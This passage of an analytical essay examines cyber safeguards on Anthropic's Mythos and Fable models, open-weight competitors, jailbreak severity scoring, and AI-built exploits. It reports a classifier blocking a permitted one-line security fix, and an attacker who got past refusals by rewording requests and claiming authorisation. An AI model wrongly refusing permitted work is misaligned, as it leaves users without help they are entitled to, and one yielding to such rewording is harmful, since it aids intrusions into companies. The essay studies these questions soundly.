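Anthropic also gives customers some of Mythos's results without letting them use the model directly. Its product Claude Security, which scans a company's code for vulnerabilities, began running on Mythos 5 in August (Anthropic, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026) and now runs on Mythos 5.2. Any customer with an Enterprise plan can use it without joining the verification programme.

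The customer chooses a code repository and Mythos searches it. For each suspected flaw, the customer gets a category, ratings for severity and confidence, and a suggested fix. They can't reply to Mythos and ask it to turn the flaw into an exploit. Anthropic reasons that most of the risk comes from people steering a model towards harmful work, so a product that returns only a fixed kind of result is much safer. The company is working with security companies to build Mythos into their products in the same way.

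This is a sensible way to find flaws, and it avoids having to guess what a user intends. But a finding still helps an attacker, as any patch does. Anthropic says in its announcement that the product scans code the customer owns, but doesn't say how it checks this. Part of the protection is that an attacker would need an Enterprise account and would still have to build the exploit.

The scanner also covers only part of a defender's work. Customers who want help applying a fix open Claude Code, where they can use the models their organisation normally has access to. If they use Fable there, the ordinary classifier applies again. Anthropic's list of what the scanner returns doesn't include a proof of concept, so a customer who doubts a finding may have to confirm it with a model that has stricter safeguards.

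Many of the volunteers who maintain open-source software also can't afford an Enterprise plan. Anthropic has set up a $35 million fund of Claude credits for organisations that help them find and patch flaws, but the credits don't change what the classifier blocks.

### A developer stopped in the middle of a fix

The remaining blocks can be very frustrating. In ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (19 November 2026), a software engineer describes asking Claude Code for any easy security improvements to a product the engineer was working on. Claude found an oversight that needed a one-line fix. The engineer told it to go ahead, but the safeguards stopped the work.

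This looks like a false positive under Anthropic's own rules. The company lists fixing identified vulnerabilities as benign, and its page on the verification programme says that nobody needs special access to patch known issues. The post does not include the exact request or name the model, so something else may have triggered the classifier. One case doesn't show how common such blocks are, but the engineer had run into the same problem before.

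The engineer then used GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, which proved that the flaw was real, helped to fix it and checked that the fix worked. If Claude had also tried to prove the flaw, that may have triggered the classifier. Anthropic's position on such proofs is still unclear. Its system card says that Fable 5.1 may write inputs that demonstrate a vulnerability, but its October page says that "exploit validation" may trigger the classifiers, and Defense Access is what unlocks, among other things, checking suspected vulnerabilities. The July rules didn't cover work that falls between repairing a flaw and exploiting it, and programmers who want to test their repairs still can't be sure what is allowed.

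The engineer knew about the verification programme and had several objections to it:

- **The wait.** The engineer expected to wait several business days for an answer. In October Anthropic aimed to reply within seven business days, and by early December it had reduced this to two days for Defense Access. That is reasonable for someone who applies in advance, but it doesn't help a person who discovers the problem halfway through a repair.
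- **Data retention.** The engineer wrote that members give up any exemption they have. This is not quite right, because organisations with an exemption for Fable or Mythos can keep it for internal work. Everyone else does have to let Anthropic keep their data.
- **Identity checks.** The engineer didn't trust Anthropic with a passport. Only one person in an organisation has to apply, so most employees would not need to hand over an ID. An independent developer has no such alternative.
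- **Needing permission at all.** The engineer was angry about having to seek approval to protect a product that was "provably" under the engineer's control. The difficulty is that a classifier cannot check such proof. This is a good reply when someone wants an exploit, but a poor one for a one-line fix that the rules already allow.

The engineer also asked whether published exploits could be adapted to work against the company's own services. This is a normal question for a defender, but an attacker would ask it in almost the same words. In this case the verification programme is more suitable than a looser classifier, because it can at least establish who is asking.

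Members of the programme have complained too. In early September paddo quoted two comments from the forum Hacker News. One member had found Fable unusable for detection engineering (writing rules that spot attacks), and another person said that Anthropic relaxed the safeguards for whole organisations and not for individual users. As written, the October changes address both complaints. Defense Access explicitly covers detection engineering, and companies on Enterprise plans can now give access to particular groups of staff. On the cheaper Team plan, access still applies to everyone.

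The engineer's last objection was that criminals don't apply for permission, because they can use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. Improving the classifier or the application process can't prevent this. GLM 5.3 did what the engineer asked without an ID check, and it would presumably have done the same for an attacker.

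## What the restriction gains when other models find the same bugs

An attacker who can get the same help from GLM 5.3 has little reason to jailbreak Fable. Blocking a request to Fable protects people only if the attacker's next-best tool would do the job worse, more slowly or at greater expense. Uplift is what a model lets an attacker do beyond what other available tools allow.

Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker could find 40 of them using the best model that anyone can download and 45 using an unguarded Fable. Fable's uplift is then 5 flaws. If Fable also does in a day what takes the other model a month, the time saved is part of the uplift too.

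The comparison depends on which tools count as available to attackers. GPT-5.5 has safeguards, and OpenAI can close an attacker's account. If every developer justified leaving its model unrestricted by pointing to a competitor's, none would restrict anything. An open-weight model is a more reliable baseline because nobody can withdraw it.

### Anthropic's tests of other models

In June Anthropic checked whether other models could repeat what Fable had done in Amazon's report. It found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models Anthropic named, down to Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit.

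Anthropic had a strong stake in this result, and it did not publish the code, the prompts or the success rates. The success rates matter because a model that finds a flaw once in fifty attempts is much less useful than one that finds it every time. Some of the flaws were also already in public catalogues, so the models' training data may have included them.

The comparison has little independent support, and nobody outside Anthropic appears to have published a repeat of it. The experts who signed the open letter also said that GPT-5.5, Opus, Sonnet and Kimi could reproduce the results, according to CyberScoop, but apparently only Moussouris had read the report. When the government lifted the controls, CyberScoop wrote that the capabilities "by all accounts, are not cutting-edge". Anthropic relayed a favourable verdict from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's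 testing centre, but it covers how hard Fable's safeguards are to get past, not what other models can find.

### When models search the same code from scratch

Anthropic asked whether other models could find flaws that Fable had already found. An attacker starts without a list of flaws, and models searching without one may find different flaws. The security company Echo had Claude Mythos 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 search the same three open-source projects. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that 121 distinct issues remained after Echo removed duplicates and false alarms. Only one of these issues turned up in all three models' searches, 20 turned up in two, and 100 turned up in just one.

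These figures imply that the other two models missed about 70% of what an average model found (100 of 143 findings). That weakens the argument that Fable's abilities are freely available elsewhere. But the small overlap could be due to chance rather than to differences in what each model is good at finding. If there were about 300 issues and each model found a random sixth of them, on average about 21 would be found by exactly two models and one or two by all three, which is close to what Echo saw. A second run of the same model might have found as many new issues as a different model did.

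If other models can find the same bugs, attackers denied any one model could search with another and would soon find most of the same flaws. Defenders can search again too, but they need to find every serious flaw because an attacker needs only one.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreaks, Cyber Jailbreak Severity, includes the uplift comparison. It has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes and add up the scores.

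| Axis | What earns a low score | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can do the same | Expert-level results, or much faster work for experts |
| Breadth | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and types of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | It took months of specialist work and remains secret | It is public, or easy to guess |

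A technique that scores zero for capability gain is rated CJS-0, whatever its other three scores would have been. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's technique should be rated CJS-0, however easy it is to guess.

Anthropic illustrates the rule with Log4Shell, a vulnerability in a logging tool used by a huge number of Java programs. The flaw became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had let a model find it that month, when no other tool could, the scale would rate the jailbreak as serious. The same jailbreak would rate as CJS-0 if it led a model to the flaw today, because every scanner now detects it.

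This is a sensible way to decide which jailbreak to fix first, but it means that when a competitor releases a capable model with weak safeguards, a jailbreak of Fable is rated less severe even though the public is in more danger. The scale measures how much one more restriction would help, which can be very little even when the danger is high.

The draft also doesn't specify how thoroughly assessors should investigate, which matters here because Amazon's researchers tried their technique only on simple flaws. Assessors may raise the calculated level, for example when a jailbreak exploits a fundamental ability that will take a long time to patch, but they may never lower it. Moussouris's claim that nobody can remove the behaviour would therefore be a reason to raise the level.

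*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes a similar test with four axes (universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion). Depth, which has no close match in Anthropic's draft, measures whether a jailbreak that works for a single question also holds up while an agent carries out a long task. The paper also proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce each reported jailbreak, try variants and test it on models from across the industry. In June this would have given officials an assessment from someone other than Anthropic.

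### How far behind open-weight models are

Restricting Fable would achieve nothing if open-weight models already matched it at everything, but they still trail closed models on cyber. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the best of them, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind as of October 2026. In July, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), put the lag at four to seven months for two earlier models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. The institute had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025.

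A lag measured in months can hide an important jump in capability. GLM-5.3 was released in August, and six to seven months earlier was January or February, before Mythos Preview appeared in April. AISI also warns that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will soon repeat the large advances of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

The size of the gap also depends on the task. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which uses known vulnerabilities, and beat Fable 5. On ExploitBench, which requires building exploits, it scored below Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

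In July, government testers found a much wider gap in exploit building when they examined Moonshot's newer model, Kimi K3. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choosing on any of ExploitBench's 41 flaws, while the strongest models did so on 20 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the strongest US models. However, it finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

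The testers switched off the US models' safeguards, so the difference is roughly what a perfect filter on those models would have kept from attackers that month. It was large for building hard exploits but close to zero for finding and reproducing known flaws, which is closer to what Amazon's researchers did.

### Attackers who don't need the best model

Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argues that dangerous models can't be kept from bad actors and that governments should focus on securing systems instead. His main example is a young man in Addis Ababa who used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. The man carelessly edited his résumé, which gave his full name, on a hacked server he used to launch attacks. His prompts were vague, and the models did most of the technical work.

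In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one request and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time he reworded the request, insisted he was authorised, and got his answer. Uren thinks he could now do the same with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model that runs on a local computer.

The case is good evidence that ordinary break-ins don't require Fable, but weaker evidence that filters are useless, because neither model had classifiers as strict as Fable's. Still, an attacker whom Fable refused could easily find another model. In Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), a security consultant describes hackers on Russian-language forums discussing how easy GLM-5.2 is to jailbreak.

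Defenders can download these models too, but many companies won't send their code to a Chinese provider or can't run a large model themselves. If Fable blocks their request, they have to use a weaker model, apply for vetted access or wait, while an attacker can find the same bugs with a downloaded model.

### Whether volume makes simple flaws dangerous

One reply is that simple flaws become dangerous in large numbers. A human expert might need days to turn one known flaw into a working exploit, while a model can work on thousands at once. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel and, for 948 of them, built working exploits that raise a user's privileges on the machine. An attacker with such a collection could try one exploit after another until one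 worked.

But an attacker who wants volume cares about price, and the open-weight models are cheaper. On tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both solved every time, AISI paid $15.17 per task for Opus 4.6 and an estimated $6.12 for GLM-5.2. Echo's search cost $303 with Mythos 5.1 and $22 with GLM-5.3. So the argument from volume justifies restricting a model only for work that cheaper models can't do, which again means difficult exploits more than simple flaws.

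A high count of public exploits can also mislead. VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploits, had reviewed more than 17,800 public proofs of concept and write-ups by mid-August, 87% of its total for all of 2025. Peterson (2026), in *Death By 20,000 PoCs*, writes that AI was driving the increase, but that fakes were common and the usual reason for rejecting an entry was that it contained no exploit code.

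### What defenders did with their head start

The best argument for restriction is that it gives defenders time. AISI describes the lag before attackers get similar tools as preparation time, when defenders with access to the strongest models can fix flaws.

With early access to Mythos Preview, Mozilla, which makes Firefox, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with roughly 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. In Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, the developers give equal credit to the model and to their own better techniques for directing models and filtering the results.

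Few projects can work at that speed. By July Anthropic had reported more than 23,000 findings from Project Glasswing, but only 126 had become entries in the public CVE catalogue, according to VulnCheck's data (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*). Maintainers may have fixed others without an entry or found that they were not real flaws. Even so, the small share suggests that checking and fixing bugs takes much longer than finding them. A six-month head start helps a project little if it needs a year to work through its reports.

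The software developer jyn argued in September that Glasswing was running out of time, because GLM 5.3-flash had made cheap hacking ability available to everyone. In jyn's view, finding and fixing the flaws had become feasible, and the hard part was getting the fixes installed.

### How many new flaws attackers use

According to VulnCheck's figures for the first half of 2026, attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 vulnerabilities found with the help of AI, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for all vulnerabilities. They had exploited one of the 126 from Glasswing. VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity concluded that, for now, frontier models were more likely to help defenders than attackers.

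The figures are limited because flaws are catalogued by people who find them in order to report them. An attacker who finds a flaw with GLM-5.3 keeps it secret, so nobody credits the discovery to AI. The 1.3% therefore reflects what happens after defenders publish, and is almost no evidence about flaws that only attackers know.

Harm can also grow while the percentage of flaws that attackers exploit stays the same. If attackers use the same small share of twice as many flaws, defenders have twice as many attacks to stop. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI was measurably changing the pace of discovery and exploitation. Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, reports that monthly disclosures doubled in 2026 and that half of the flaws found by AI let an attacker run code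 remotely. Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, adds that the number of exploitations grew by almost 100%.

VulnCheck saw less growth in quick attacks. Attackers targeted about 200 vulnerabilities within 31 days of publication, roughly as many as before, although far more were being published. But its data end in June, before GLM-5.3 came out.

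What happened after that release is harder to interpret. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in early autumn that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked in April, because GLM-5.3 had crossed the same threshold and little had changed. A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures that people called Black October followed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his argument but is nervous about it, and concedes that "fine" may undersell the turbulence. We can't tell what open models did from either the quiet period or the wave, because Epoch AI's lag suggests that GLM-5.3 had not reached Mythos's level, and defenders may have been behind the burst of disclosures.

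### Attacks built from published fixes

Finding more flaws also means publishing more fixes, and each fix shows attackers where to look. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits before users receive them*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to Firefox users. For all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, the model built a web page that stole a file from any visitor's computer.

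Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing and took between 12 and 48 hours. Setting up the experiment cost much more, and total spending on Firefox exceeded $100,000. The attacks on the latest versions also relied on a second, previously unpublished flaw, which Mozilla has since patched. Similar attempts on Google Chrome cost about another $100,000 and failed.

This was exploit development, which Fable's classifiers still block, and no provider's safeguards stopped it. So by October, the restriction on Fable had delayed this kind of work on Firefox by a few months at most. It may still have been delaying it on Chrome.

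Ament and colleagues recommend that developers keep fixes private until they are ready to ship and then release them faster. Firefox and Chrome already update every week, but an attacker who needs two days can still attack between updates. Software that its owners update once a year is exposed for far longer, no matter how many months pass before attackers get a better model.
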